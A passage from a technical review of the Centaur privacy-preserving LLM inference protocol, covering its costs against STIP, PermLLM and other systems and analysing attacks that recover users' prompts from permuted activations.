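The server can then compute $QK^\top$ in its normal order, which $\pi_s$ was meant to hide. In BERT and GPT-2, these scores would lack the bias terms, which the server doesn't have. LLaMA has no such biases, so with a model like it, the server could compute every later layer by itself, and the shares would hide those activations only from the developer.

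In a decoder, the server can find $\pi_s$ even more easily, because the mask gives it away. Take three tokens, with the last column of the scores moved to the front:

$$\begin{pmatrix}a&-\infty&-\infty\\b&c&-\infty\\d&e&f\end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}-\infty&a&-\infty\\-\infty&b&c\\f&d&e\end{pmatrix}$$

The first token can attend only to itself, so the one finite entry in the first row shows that the middle column belongs to the first token. The second row has one more finite entry, in the right-hand column, so that column must belong to the second token and the left-hand column to the third. Yuan and colleagues decided against permuting tokens in their system, STIP, because the cloud knows the mask and could infer the order from it. The same reasoning applies to GPT-2 in Centaur, since the companies add the mask before they shuffle the scores.

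Short prompts are another weakness. Luo and colleagues themselves criticise permuting tokens because an attacker can try every order of a short prompt. Five tokens, for example, have only 120 possible orders. The same criticism applies to $\pi_s$.

### Why the developer must not reconstruct

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, describe Centaur with the opposite role for the developer, who adds the shares and sees the permuted hidden states. They later refer more generally to "the parties performing inference" and note that the server has the permuted weights.

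In Luo and colleagues' algorithms for softmax, GELU, LayerNorm and the hyperbolic tangent, the developer sends its share to the server, which adds it to its own. Their security analysis also describes the developer sending its share to the server.

The server must reconstruct $X\pi$, because a permutation hides activations only from a party that doesn't know it. The developer drew $\pi$, so it could multiply $X\pi$ by $\pi^\top$ to get the activations in their normal order. It also owns the embedding table, so if it saw the token vectors before the first LayerNorm, it could subtract the position vectors, find each row in the table and read the prompt.

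The mix-up does not invalidate Thomas and colleagues' attack. The attacker must see permuted hidden states and run the model on guesses, and the server in Centaur can do both.

In Centaur, the server has the embedding table with its columns permuted. Both companies need this table, $W_E\pi$, to look up the tokens, and Luo and colleagues list it among the weights that the server receives. Its columns are in the same order as those of the token vectors the server reconstructs, which makes it much easier to recover the prompt. Thomas and colleagues also write that in both STIP and Centaur the user has the embedding table and the server doesn't, but this is true only of STIP.

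### STIP and PermLLM

Centaur combines ideas from two kinds of system. STIP relies on permutations alone, while PermLLM, like Centaur, combines them with additive shares.

| | STIP | PermLLM | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who computes the layers | server | model owner and client | developer and server |
| Who sees permuted activations | server | client | server |
| Who knows the permutations of the hidden states | developer; client knows the one for the input | model owner and a helper | developer and client |
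| Attention scores | normal order | separate order for each row | one column order for all rows |
| Who has the embedding table | client | model owner | developer; server has it with permuted columns |

In STIP, the client looks up its token vectors, permutes them and sends $X\pi$ to the server. The client therefore has to store the embedding table, which takes 903 MiB for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. The server runs the ordinary code with permuted weights and returns a permuted answer.

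Yuan and colleagues call the scheme semi-symmetric because the client knows only the input and output permutations, while the developer keeps three more secret for each layer. These extra permutations limit the damage if the server learns the real token vectors for one prompt. The server could then find $\pi$ by matching the columns of those vectors with the columns of $X\pi$. If $\pi$ were the only permutation, the server could also put all the weights back in order.

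One of the private permutations, $\pi_1$, applies to the columns of the queries and keys:

$$W_Q' = \pi^\top W_Q\pi_1, \qquad W_K' = \pi^\top W_K\pi_1$$

The server gets $Q\pi_1$ and $K\pi_1$, and $\pi_1$ cancels in their product for the same reason as $\sigma$ above. The server therefore sees every score in its normal place, and Luo and colleagues recovered almost entire prompts from such scores. With several heads, $\pi_1$ must also keep the columns of each head together, or the scores would be wrong.

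In the 2026 version of STIP, the first layer's softmax runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the cloud's software can't read. The middle layers still run outside it, so the server sees their scores in the normal order. Yuan and colleagues used STIP for three months with a proprietary 70-billion-parameter model. They kept ten copies of the model, each with different permutations, and measured 12% more latency than without protection.

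PermLLM uses the older arrangement, in which a helper prepares random material in advance. At the nonlinear steps, the client receives the permuted activations, applies the function and splits the result into secret shares again. Zheng and colleagues point out that this prevents the model owner from searching for a prompt that matches the activations, because the owner never sees them. Thomas and colleagues include PermLLM among the schemes their attack breaks, but only the client sees the permuted activations in PermLLM, and the client has no need to recover a prompt it wrote.

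In PermLLM, the permutation has to protect the weights. If the client could see activations in their normal order, it could collect the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix and solve for its entries, so the client must not know the permutation. In Zheng and colleagues' text, the client draws the permutation, but their algorithms give it to the model owner. Only the second arrangement keeps the weights hidden.

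The client also can't see the model's final scores in the normal order, because enough of them would reveal the embedding table. It receives them in permuted order, chooses the position of the next token, and sends that position to the owner in encrypted form. The owner then uses private information retrieval to look up the real token under encryption without learning which one it is.

PermLLM shuffles shared values without multiplying by a permutation matrix. Let the owner hold $x_0$ and the client hold $x_1$, and write $\pi[x]$ for $x$ in its new order. The helper learns $\pi$ from the owner, draws two random vectors $r_0$ and $r_1$ and gives both to the client. It gives the owner only $\Delta = \pi[r_0] - r_1$. When the activations are ready, the client sends $x_1 - r_0$ and the owner computes:

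$$\pi[x_0] + \pi[x_1 - r_0] + \Delta = \pi[x] - r_1$$

The owner and the client each hold a share of the shuffled vector, and the client's share is $r_1$. The owner sends its share to the client, who adds $r_1$ to get $\pi[x]$. After the function is applied, the two parties use the same method with the inverse permutation to restore the order.

For one head's 128 × 128 scores, the first shuffle needs 128 KiB of messages. Centaur's shared product with $\pi_s$ needs 512 KiB because both companies must mask both matrices. PermLLM can also shuffle each row in a different order, which a single permutation matrix can't do.

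Centaur could use this method for its scores if the developer held $\pi_s$, as in Luo and colleagues' overview. This would be safe because the developer never sees the scores. The client would deal $r_0$, $r_1$ and $\Delta$ instead of the triples. If each row had its own order, the mask would no longer show which column belongs to which token, only how many tokens each row can attend to. But the server could still compute $Q$ and $K$ from the hidden states and the permuted weights, so the scores would be no safer from a server that did this.

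## Time and traffic with and without reconstruction

To have the server apply GELU, softmax or LayerNorm, the developer sends its share of the activation and later receives a new share. Both shares use 64-bit numbers, so each entry takes 128 bits of traffic, and an $n \times n$ matrix requires $128n^2$ bits. Luo and colleagues give the same figure. They count two rounds, because the server can't apply the function until the developer's share arrives.

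If the server sent the developer a seed for the new share before the prompt arrived, each reconstruction would need only one round and 64 bits per entry. In Centaur's algorithms, the server sends the new share every time, so the figures below include communication in both directions.

For one layer of BERT-base with 128 tokens, GELU requires 6 MiB of traffic with reconstruction and 354 MB in SHAFT, which computes it on shares. Softmax requires 3 MiB with reconstruction and 366 MB in SHAFT, but Centaur also has to shuffle the scores and values, which adds 10.5 MiB.

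Reconstruction has much less of an advantage over crude replacements. MPCFormer replaces GELU with $0.125x^2 + 0.25x + 0.5$, which needs only one squaring. Squaring a shared value requires 128 bits of traffic and one round, so in principle reconstruction saves no traffic and needs an extra round, though it gives the exact function. In Luo and colleagues' tests, Centaur still needed only half as much GELU traffic as the baseline with the least. This would make sense if the baseline squared values with an ordinary multiplication, which requires 256 bits, instead of the special method for squares.

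### Rounds and traffic in one layer

The table counts everything the developer and the server exchange in one layer of BERT-base with 128 tokens.

| Step | Traffic | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $QK^\top$ | 3 MiB | 1 |
| Shuffling the scores | 6 MiB | 1 |
| Softmax | 3 MiB | 2 |
| Shuffling $V$ | 4.5 MiB | none extra |
| $PV$ | 4.5 MiB | 1 |
| LayerNorm after attention | 1.5 MiB | 2 |
| GELU | 6 MiB | 2 |
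| LayerNorm after the feed-forward network | 1.5 MiB | 2 |
| Total | 30 MiB | 11 |

Shuffling $V$ needs no extra round because the companies can do it while they compute the scores. The 12 layers take 132 rounds, and the LayerNorm after the embedding and the hyperbolic tangent before the classifier take two more each. The total is 136 rounds and about 379 MB of traffic.

If a round trip takes 80 milliseconds, each message takes 40 milliseconds to arrive, so the companies spend 5.4 seconds waiting. At 100 megabits per second, sending the data takes another 30 seconds. The next table gives the same calculation for the three networks that Luo and colleagues simulated. It leaves out computation time.

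| Network | Waiting | Sending data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 gigabits per second, 0.8 ms | 0.05 s | 1.0 s |
| 200 megabits per second, 40 ms | 2.7 s | 15 s |
| 100 megabits per second, 80 ms | 5.4 s | 30 s |

Waiting makes up about 15% of the total time on both slow networks. If the link can carry full traffic in both directions at once, both companies can send their masked matrices at the same time, and the 30 seconds fall to about 21.

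For short prompts, unlike longer ones, waiting on communication rounds takes more time than sending the data. With 8 tokens, sending the data takes about one second at 100 megabits per second, but the companies still wait 5.4 seconds on rounds because the number of rounds doesn't depend on prompt length.

Computing on shares takes far more rounds than computing after reconstruction. CrypTen's softmax needs 116 rounds for a row of 128 scores, so softmax alone would add 56 seconds of waiting over 12 layers on the 80-millisecond connection. Centaur's softmax needs three rounds per layer, including the shuffle, which adds 1.4 seconds over the 12 layers.

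### Measured speed

Luo and colleagues built Centaur in CrypTen and ran it on three servers with A100 GPUs, using a Linux tool to limit bandwidth and add delay. They compared it with PUMA, MPCFormer and SecFormer on four models: BERT-base, BERT-large (340 million parameters, 24 layers), the smallest GPT-2 (117 million, 12 layers) and GPT-2 large (774 million, 36 layers). They timed one input at a time and averaged ten runs.

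Centaur was 5.0 to 30.4 times as fast as the other systems on the two large models. Its lead was somewhat greater on the slow network. With BERT-large, it was 5.1 to 24.2 times as fast at 3 gigabits per second and 6.3 to 30.4 times as fast at 100 megabits. The gains differ greatly between the parts of the model:

| Part of the model | Speed-up, BERT-large | Speed-up, GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 364–378 | 67–83 |
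| Linear layers | 1.8–2.2 | 2.0–2.8 |
| Softmax | 3.2–93.3 | 3.7–105.5 |
| GELU | 1.4–66.8 | 1.5–76.5 |
| LayerNorm | 8.6–50.1 | 9.3–29.5 |
| Output layers | 7.6–11.6 | 194–291 |

The largest gains for softmax and GELU come from the comparison with PUMA, which approximates both functions closely. The smallest come from comparisons with systems that use quadratic replacements, where the gain for GELU is only 40 to 50%.

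LayerNorm shows the effect of rounds most clearly. Centaur reduced LayerNorm's traffic only about threefold but made it at least 8.6 times as fast. Computing an inverse square root on shares transfers little data but takes many rounds, and reconstruction avoids nearly all of them.

The gain in the linear layers comes from the permuted weights. The baselines split the weights into shares and need a multiplication triple for every projection. Luo and colleagues found that avoiding this halved the traffic in these layers. A protocol could keep this saving and still compute GELU on shares, because GELU works on each number separately, regardless of order.

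The gain in GPT-2's output layers is large because computing a softmax on shares over its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens takes a lot of time and traffic. BERT's classifier has only a few outputs.

Luo and colleagues measured 1,066 seconds for PUMA and 255 seconds for MPCFormer with BERT-base on the 200-megabit network. If Centaur's speedup over them was about the same as with BERT-large, it took roughly 40 seconds. By the count above, about 18 of those seconds were spent waiting and sending data. *EncFormer* reports 4.5 milliseconds for the unprotected model, so Centaur would be about 9,000 times slower on this network. Even at 3 gigabits per second, sending the data alone takes more than 200 times as long as unprotected inference.

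Luo and colleagues write that PUMA spent 1,052 seconds transmitting 94 GB, which can't be right as printed, because sending that much data over a 200-megabit-per-second link would take 3,760 seconds. They probably meant gigabits, which would make the total 11.75 GB, close to the 10.8 GB that Lu and colleagues measured for PUMA. Centaur reduced traffic by up to 37.1 times on BERT-base, and dividing 11.75 GB by 37.1 gives 317 MB, reasonably close to the 379 MB counted above. The ratios between systems would be correct in either unit.

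### Accuracy

Centaur's server applies the original functions, so the developer doesn't need to change or retrain the model. Luo and colleagues tested BERT on five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and GPT-2 on two collections of Wikipedia text. For GPT-2 they measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model chooses between, so lower is better. For each system that replaces the original functions, the table shows the result without retraining, then the result with it.

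| Model and measure | Plaintext | Centaur | PUMA | SecFormer | MPCFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, average score | 79.7 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 75.9 / 78.8 | 48.0 / 75.4 |
| BERT-large, average score | 82.1 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 79.6 / 80.8 | 36.7 / 56.1 |
| Smallest GPT-2, perplexity on Wikitext-103 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 131.0 / 130.9 | 520.0 / 522.3 |
| GPT-2 large, perplexity on Wikitext-103 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 143.1 / 140.6 | 396.2 / 402.5 |

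Without retraining, MPCFormer's replacements make the model nearly useless. Its quadratic is a poor match for GELU, giving 1.5 for an input of −4, where GELU is practically zero. Retraining helps most when there is plenty of data. With BERT-large, MPCFormer scored 4.6 points below plaintext on a task with 108,000 training examples, but 16.3 points below on one with 2,500. On CoLA, a test of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, it scored zero, no better than guessing, even after retraining.

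Retraining barely helped GPT-2. Part of the reason may be that Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it on batches of two texts for at most five passes through the data, while BERT got batches of 64 or 256 and up to 100 passes. The GPT-2 results therefore don't show how well a carefully retrained model could do.

PUMA also matches plaintext in all 14 tests, so Centaur is more accurate only than systems with rough replacements. The perfect match is a little surprising for both systems, because PUMA's polynomials only approximate the functions and Centaur still rescales its matrix products on shares. At the failure rates estimated earlier for local truncation, one in 76 to one in 300 inferences, Centaur should lose between 0.1 and 0.6 points on the largest GLUE task if each failure leaves the answer with a 50% chance of being correct. Perhaps failures were rarer because many of the test sentences are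 shorter than 128 tokens.

### Larger models and longer texts

Even the largest of the four models, GPT-2 large, is small by current standards. Das and colleagues looked for the largest dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) run under conventional cryptographic protection. The record rose from 340 million parameters in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, and has not risen since.

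The 7-billion-parameter result came from PUMA, which needs 164 seconds and 2.1 GB for each additional token on a 20-gigabit-per-second network. Sending the data takes less than a second of that time. At 100 megabits per second, sending it would take 168 seconds, so reducing traffic helps much more on a slow network.

The length of the text matters too. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens and GPT-2 at most 1,024, and a patient's record could easily be longer. *ROSETTA* (2026), a system based on homomorphic encryption, reports taking 1.3 to 6.8 minutes on graphics processors to generate one token with 512 to 8,000 tokens of context, not counting the time to process the prompt.

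The traffic for Centaur's softmax grows with the square of the prompt length. For an 8,000-token prompt in a model with LLaMA-7B's 32 layers and 32 heads, the companies would exchange about 1 TB just to reconstruct the scores and return the attention weights. Shuffling the scores would add about twice that amount.

Luo and colleagues also do not describe a key-value cache for Centaur. Ordinary software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, so it processes only one new token at each step. Without a cache, the companies run the whole text through the model again for every token they generate. If the client sends 100 tokens and wants 100 back, the model processes 14,950 tokens in total without a cache, about 75 times the 199 it would process with one.

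### Preparing the triples

Luo and colleagues do not report a separate time for preparing and delivering the multiplication triples, which is the client's job in their design. The products that shuffle the scores and values also need triples. For a 128-token prompt in BERT-base, the client has to upload at least 54 MiB of triples, even if it replaces everything it can with seeds, plus 30 MiB for the prompt itself.

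On a home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second, the triples take about 45 seconds to upload and the prompt about 25. The client can send the triples in advance but not the prompt. If the two companies have a fast link between them, a user at home could therefore spend longer uploading than the companies spend on the inference.

### Stronger baselines and independent tests

PUMA, MPCFormer and SecFormer are weak competitors by the standards of 2026. Luo and colleagues cite SIGMA, BOLT and BumbleBee but did not run any of them, and FuseFSS appeared only after Centaur. Comparing published traffic for a 128-token prompt in BERT-base gives a better idea of what reconstruction saves:

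| System | Traffic during inference | Compared with Centaur's 0.38 GB |
|---|---|---|
| SHAFT | 10.5 GB | 28 times |
| BumbleBee | 6.4 GB | 17 times |
| EncFormer | 2.2 GB | 6 times |
| FuseFSS | 0.9 GB | 2.4 times |

Centaur's figure is the count from the first table, so it was calculated rather than measured. FuseFSS's figure does not include its keys.

I think FuseFSS is the most important comparison for a company choosing between the two approaches. At 1 gigabit per second, FuseFSS processes this prompt in about 16 seconds once the keys are in place. Sending Centaur's data alone would take 3 seconds, so reconstruction could make inference at most about five times as fast as FuseFSS, far less than the 30-fold gain over PUMA. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public, but neither company sees an activation.

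This difference in privacy complicates every comparison between Centaur and systems that compute on shares. Das and colleagues treat two results as directly comparable only if, among other conditions, the systems protect and leak the same things. Of the 1,891 possible pairs among their 62 systems, only one met every condition, because one group had deliberately reimplemented the other's system. Centaur would not be comparable with any of its own three baselines because its server sees permuted activations. By their definitions, its speed-up comes partly from weaker privacy assumptions and partly from a better protocol.

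There appear to be no independent measurements of Centaur, so its published speed-ups rest on its developers' own tests. Das and colleagues include STIP in their audit but do not cite Centaur. *FESC* (2026) compares its system for long texts with eight others, including MPCFormer, SIGMA, SHAFT, BumbleBee and EncFormer, but not with Centaur. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reran representative systems under standard conditions for *SoK: Private Transformer-Based Model Inference*, but they don't name the systems in their abstract.

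## Recovering prompts from the reconstructed activations

Centaur's server sees millions of real activations for every prompt, and only their order is secret. Luo and colleagues argue that keeping the order secret is enough to protect the client. Thomas and colleagues recovered nearly every prompt they tried from activations shuffled more thoroughly than Centaur's.

### The case for shuffled activations

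Luo and colleagues acknowledge that permutations don't give the provable security of additive shares. Their argument starts with the number of possible orders. A hidden state in BERT-base has 768 entries, which can be arranged in 768! (about $10^{1884}$) ways. Zheng and colleagues make the same argument for the attention scores in PermLLM. Large language models have at least 32 heads, and shuffling the heads alone gives 32! orders, more than $2^{117}$.

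Critics of the method accept these numbers. In *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, Pal, Choi and colleagues calculate that a hidden state with 1,000 entries can be ordered in about $10^{2567}$ ways. Even if every atom in the universe tested orderings as fast as physics allows, trying them all would take far longer than the age of the universe.

An attacker could avoid this search if the entries were easy to recognise. For example, if one entry were usually large and another usually close to zero, the server could find both whatever order they were in. Luo and colleagues measured how much the entries' distributions differ using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The average across the entries of a hidden state was between 0.044 and 0.061, so the distributions are similar. Classifiers they trained to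 tell the entries apart also failed.

Their theoretical argument uses distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two random quantities depend on each other. It ranges from 0 to 1, and it is 0 only if the quantities are independent. Luo and colleagues cite this inequality from earlier work:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Dcor}(o,\, oW_A\pi)\right] \leq \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Dcor}(o,\, oW_B)\right]$$

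Here $o$ is a vector with $d$ entries, $W_A$ is a random $d \times d$ matrix, $\pi$ is a random permutation and $W_B$ is a random $d \times 1$ matrix. The right-hand side therefore reduces the vector to a single weighted sum. On average, the shuffled output of a random linear layer depends no more strongly on its input than this one number does. Other researchers had used such reductions to protect data, so Luo and colleagues conclude that shuffled activations are at least as private as those reductions.

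### Centaur's attack tests

Luo and colleagues also ran three published attacks on the first layer of BERT-large and GPT-2 large. SIP trains a network to turn activations back into text. EIA and BRE both start with a dummy input and adjust it until the model produces activations like the observed ones. EIA searches among tokens, while BRE adjusts the token vectors directly.

The table shows how much of the text each attack recovered, measured by ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the recovered text and the original share. A perfect copy scores 100%. Each figure is an average over four sets of activations, and the "random" columns show the attacks' scores when run on random numbers.

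| Attack | BERT-large, normal order | BERT-large, permuted | BERT-large, random | GPT-2 large, normal order | GPT-2 large, permuted | GPT-2 large, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIP | 84.1% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 87.6% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| EIA | 59.2% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 91.0% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| BRE | 38.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 75.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The contrast is clearest for the attention scores $QK^\top$. EIA recovered 100% of the text with BERT-large and 96.7% with GPT-2 large when the scores were in their normal order, but about 1.4% with either model when they were permuted.

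Luo and colleagues then searched for the permutation itself, using a genetic algorithm and a gradient-based method. When they told the attacker which activations belonged to the five most frequent tokens, the better method recovered 14.5% of the text. Even when they guided the search by the true quality of the recovered text, which a real attacker couldn't measure, they recovered only 28.4%.

These results are less reassuring than they look because the first three attacks treat the permuted activations as if they were in their normal order. SIP's network, for instance, was trained on unpermuted activations and then applied to permuted ones, so it was bound to fail.

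A fairer test, which nobody seems to have published, would train the network on shuffled activations. This should be possible because Centaur uses the same $\pi$ for every prompt until the developer uploads new weights. The network first multiplies the activations by a weight matrix, and training can arrange the rows of that matrix in any order. SIP should then do about as well as it did on the normal order, where it recovered between 79% and 96% for the three sets of activations in BERT-large other than the scores. Luo and colleagues assume an attacker with unlimited access to the model's components, who could easily collect the training data.

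### Guessing one token at a time

The vocabulary-matching attack of Thomas and colleagues runs possible tokens through the model and checks which one produces the observed numbers, without searching for the permutation.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and the server sees the first token's hidden state as (0.2, −1.1, 0.7, 0.4), in an unknown order. It runs each word through the model, sorts the entries of every vector and adds up the differences:

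| Word | Hidden state | Sorted | Distance from the observed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | (0.7, 0.2, 0.4, −1.1) | (−1.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7) | 0 |
| fever | (0.3, −0.9, 0.8, 0.1) | (−0.9, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8) | 0.5 |
| cough | (−0.6, 0.5, 1.2, −0.2) | (−0.6, −0.2, 0.5, 1.2) | 1.5 |

The first word is "no". The server then runs "no no", "no fever" and "no cough", and compares the second hidden state of each with the second hidden state it observed. It repeats this process to the end of the prompt. The method works because each hidden state in a decoder depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the server can test a word without knowing what follows.

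Zheng and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could try every possible input and compare the sets of shuffled entries, but they assumed this would take exponential computing power. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about $10^{255}$ possible prompts of 50 tokens. But if the attacker can identify each token before moving on to the next, it needs at most $128{,}256 \times 50$ guesses, or about 6.4 million.

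The number of permutations doesn't matter because sorting discards the order but keeps all the values. The attacker needs only 17 bits of information to identify one token out of 128,256, and a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096 values.

The argument for safety therefore fails because it relies on the unstated and false premise that the server must undo the permutation before it can read the prompt. Luo and colleagues also argue that context disguises a token, because the same word has different hidden states in different sentences. In a decoder, however, the context consists of earlier tokens, which the attacker has already recovered, so it can calculate their effect exactly.

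Shuffling the tokens as well adds little protection. Only one of the observed hidden states can belong to the first token, so the attacker compares each guess for that token with all of them. When it finds a match, it removes that state and searches the rest for the second token's state.

In practice, the numbers never match exactly because graphics processors round differently from one run to the next. Thomas and colleagues therefore accept a guess if the total difference is below a threshold, which they set using 50 sample prompts. If no guess passes, they take the closest one. They also use a language model to try the most likely tokens first, which reduces the average number of guesses to about 100 per token. Storing the keys and values of recovered tokens speeds up the attack by another factor of about 20.

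They tested the attack on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens, all more recent than the models' training data. In the hardest version, every hidden state had its own secret order and the tokens were shuffled too. The table shows how many prompts they recovered without a single mistake:

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 16 | Layer 21 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
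| Gemma-2-2B | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 97.6% |

Even the lowest figure means only about one error per 2,000 tokens, if the errors are independent. Thomas and colleagues found that most failures without any permutation involved line breaks, hyphens or accidentally repeated words. In these cases the language model suggested a wrong token early, and that token's hidden state was close enough to pass the threshold. Searching the whole vocabulary would avoid such errors but take longer.

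The attack took about two minutes per prompt with Gemma-2-2B, just over one minute with Llama-3.1-8B, and between two and five minutes with Gemma-2-27B, depending on the threshold. Vocabulary size affected the time more than model size did.

*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, presents the attack for models with public weights, where any party can run the model. Centaur is meant for private weights, but its server has a permuted copy of them and can use the permuted model to test guesses just as well.

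### What distance correlation leaves out

Thomas and colleagues also dispute the theoretical argument. They call a quantity $\delta$-reconstructible from another if some function of the second gives the first to within $\delta$, with probability one. If distance correlation measured privacy, a pair with a lower value should be harder to reconstruct. They construct two pairs for which the opposite is true:

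- $W$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent standard normal variables, and $X = \rho W + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\,\varepsilon$ with $\rho$ between 0.945 and 1. The distance correlation between $W$ and $X$ is above 0.841, but the noise makes it impossible to be certain of $W$ to within $\delta$.
- $Y$ is symmetric around zero and lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, and $Z = |Y|$. Their distance correlation is at most $2^{-1/4}$, which is just under 0.841. But an observer can always reconstruct $Y$ to within $\delta$ by guessing zero.

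The proof is correct, but the second pair is a poor model of a leak. Guessing zero works without using $Z$, so $Z$ hasn't leaked anything.

An input can be recovered exactly even when its distance correlation with the output is low. For example, suppose BERT's 30,522 tokens are numbered, and a random table assigns each one a unique new number from the same range. For a randomly chosen token, the distance correlation between the two numbers is only about 0.01, because no pattern connects them. Yet anyone with the table can look up the original token without error. The server is in much the same position because it has a model that turns any guess at the prompt into activations.

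The inequality also holds only on average over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular trained model. And it applies to one vector at a time, whereas the attack exploits how a token's hidden state depends on the tokens before it.

Finally, even a single weighted sum may not be private. For Llama-3.1-8B, Thomas and colleagues show that random weighted sums of two different hidden states often differ clearly. With standard normal weights, the sums differ by at least 1/64 of the total difference between the states' entries with a probability of at least 32%. They suggest that their attack might work on such sums but did not test it. One sum would probably only narrow the 128,256 candidates to a shortlist, because many of their sums would be too close together to tell apart after rounding. Centaur's server, however, sees at least 768 numbers per token rather than one.

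### Looking up tokens in Centaur's embedding table

Thomas and colleagues took their hidden states from ordinary runs of Gemma and Llama, not from Centaur. Centaur's fixed-point rounding errors are smaller than those of these models' usual 16-bit floating-point numbers, so they shouldn't interfere with the attack. The type of model matters more. After BERT's first attention step, each token's hidden state depends on every other token, so the attacker can't test a guess for one token without knowing the rest. The attack therefore applies to GPT-2 but not to BERT's later hidden states.

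In other respects, Centaur is an easier target than the models in the test, because all its hidden states have their columns in the same order. If the server runs a guess through the permuted weights, the result comes out in that order too, so the server doesn't need to sort anything.

To test a guess, the server needs the token vectors. Thomas and colleagues assumed that Centaur's server lacks them, and suggested two ways to get them. Some models reuse the embedding table as their output layer, so the server can take the vectors from there. Otherwise, it can collect token vectors from many users' prompts and work out which token each one represents, as if solving a substitution cipher.

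Centaur's server needs neither method because it already has $W_E\pi$, the embedding table with permuted columns. It also reconstructs $TW_E\pi$ for the first LayerNorm, so it doesn't need to guess.

Each row of the prompt matrix $T$ has a single 1, so each row of $TW_E\pi$ is simply a row of $W_E\pi$. Suppose the server's table contains these three tokens:

| Token | Row of $W_E\pi$ |
|---|---|
| no | (0.8, −0.4, 0.2) |
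| fever | (0.3, 0.9, −0.2) |
| cough | (−0.5, 0.1, 0.7) |

If the server reconstructs the rows (0.8, −0.4, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.9, −0.2), it can look them up in the table and recover "no fever". It doesn't need to find $\pi$, because the columns of both matrices are in the same order.

BERT complicates this slightly by adding a vector for each position (and another that separates the first text from the second). With a public model, the server can find these vectors in the published weights. If they are secret, it can compare two prompts. Let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be the vectors of two tokens that appear at the same position in different prompts, and let $p$ be everything BERT adds at that position. Subtraction removes $p$:

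$$(e_a + p)\pi - (e_b + p)\pi = e_a\pi - e_b\pi$$

BERT's vocabulary gives fewer than a billion pairs of tokens, which a computer can easily search. Once the server has identified the pair, it can calculate $p\pi$ and use it to read the token at that position in every later prompt. LLaMA doesn't add position vectors to its input, so the simple lookup is enough.

This lookup is inferred from Centaur's published algorithm, not taken from a published attack. It works on BERT because no operation has yet combined information from different tokens. Luo and colleagues would have missed it in their tests, which began with the first layer's attention scores. If the algorithm is correct as printed, a semi-honest server can read the client's whole prompt before the first layer begins.

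The developer could also shuffle the rows of the table so that the server wouldn't know which token each row represents. *DeepInvert* (2026) describes this defence as weak on its own, because an attacker can often identify the tokens by comparing their vectors with those of a public model. Withholding the table from the server would prevent the direct lookup, but GPT-2 also uses its embedding table as its output layer, so the server would still receive the same vectors, in permuted form, with the other weights.

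### Putting the attention scores back in order

In a decoder, the mask reveals the permutation of the attention scores, $\pi_s$, as the earlier example with three tokens showed. Token $i$ can't attend to token $j$ if $j$ comes later, so column $j$ has $j - 1$ masked entries, in rows 1 to $j - 1$. No two columns have the same number of masked entries, so counting them reveals each column's original position.

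Suppose the server reconstructs the scores for a five-token prompt and counts 3, 0, 4, 1 and 2 masked entries in the columns from left to right. Adding one to each count gives the original positions, which are 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3. A 128-token prompt has about $10^{215}$ possible column orders, but the server can find the right one by counting. Fixed-point numbers can't represent minus infinity, so a large negative value is used instead, but it is still easy to recognise.

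This, too, is an inference from Centaur's algorithms, and nobody appears to have published it as an attack on Centaur. The closest source is the later version of STIP, which warns about the mask. Yuan and colleagues observe in their 2023 paper that the mask prevents a decoder from giving equivalent results when the tokens are reordered.

BERT has no such mask, but the server can compare two versions of the same scores. It knows the hidden states and the permuted weights, so it can compute the queries and keys in their normal order, except for the biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$. Let $q_i$ and $k_j$ be the query and key without biases. The real score, before the division by 8, is:

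$$(q_i + b_Q)\cdot(k_j + b_K) = q_i\cdot k_j + q_i\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot k_j + b_Q\cdot b_K$$

The second term is the same for the whole row, the third is the same for the whole column, and the last never changes. The server can therefore remove all three by subtracting the mean of each row and then the mean of each column. Here is an example with two tokens:

| | Server's own scores, without biases | Reconstructed scores, with biases and shuffled columns |
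|---|---|---|
| Before subtracting the means | $\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\4&0\end{pmatrix}$ |
| After subtracting the means | $\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$ |

The two matrices in the bottom row have the same columns in a different order, so the server can see that $\pi_s$ swapped the two tokens. With 128 tokens and 12 heads, it has plenty of numbers to compare. It can then restore the real scores to their normal order.

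The tests showed that EIA can recover nearly all of the text from such scores. To use EIA, the server would also have to run its own inputs through the model, which is easiest if the weights are public. Without the embedding table, the server could restore the order but would have more trouble turning the scores into words.

### Whether hidden states determine the prompt

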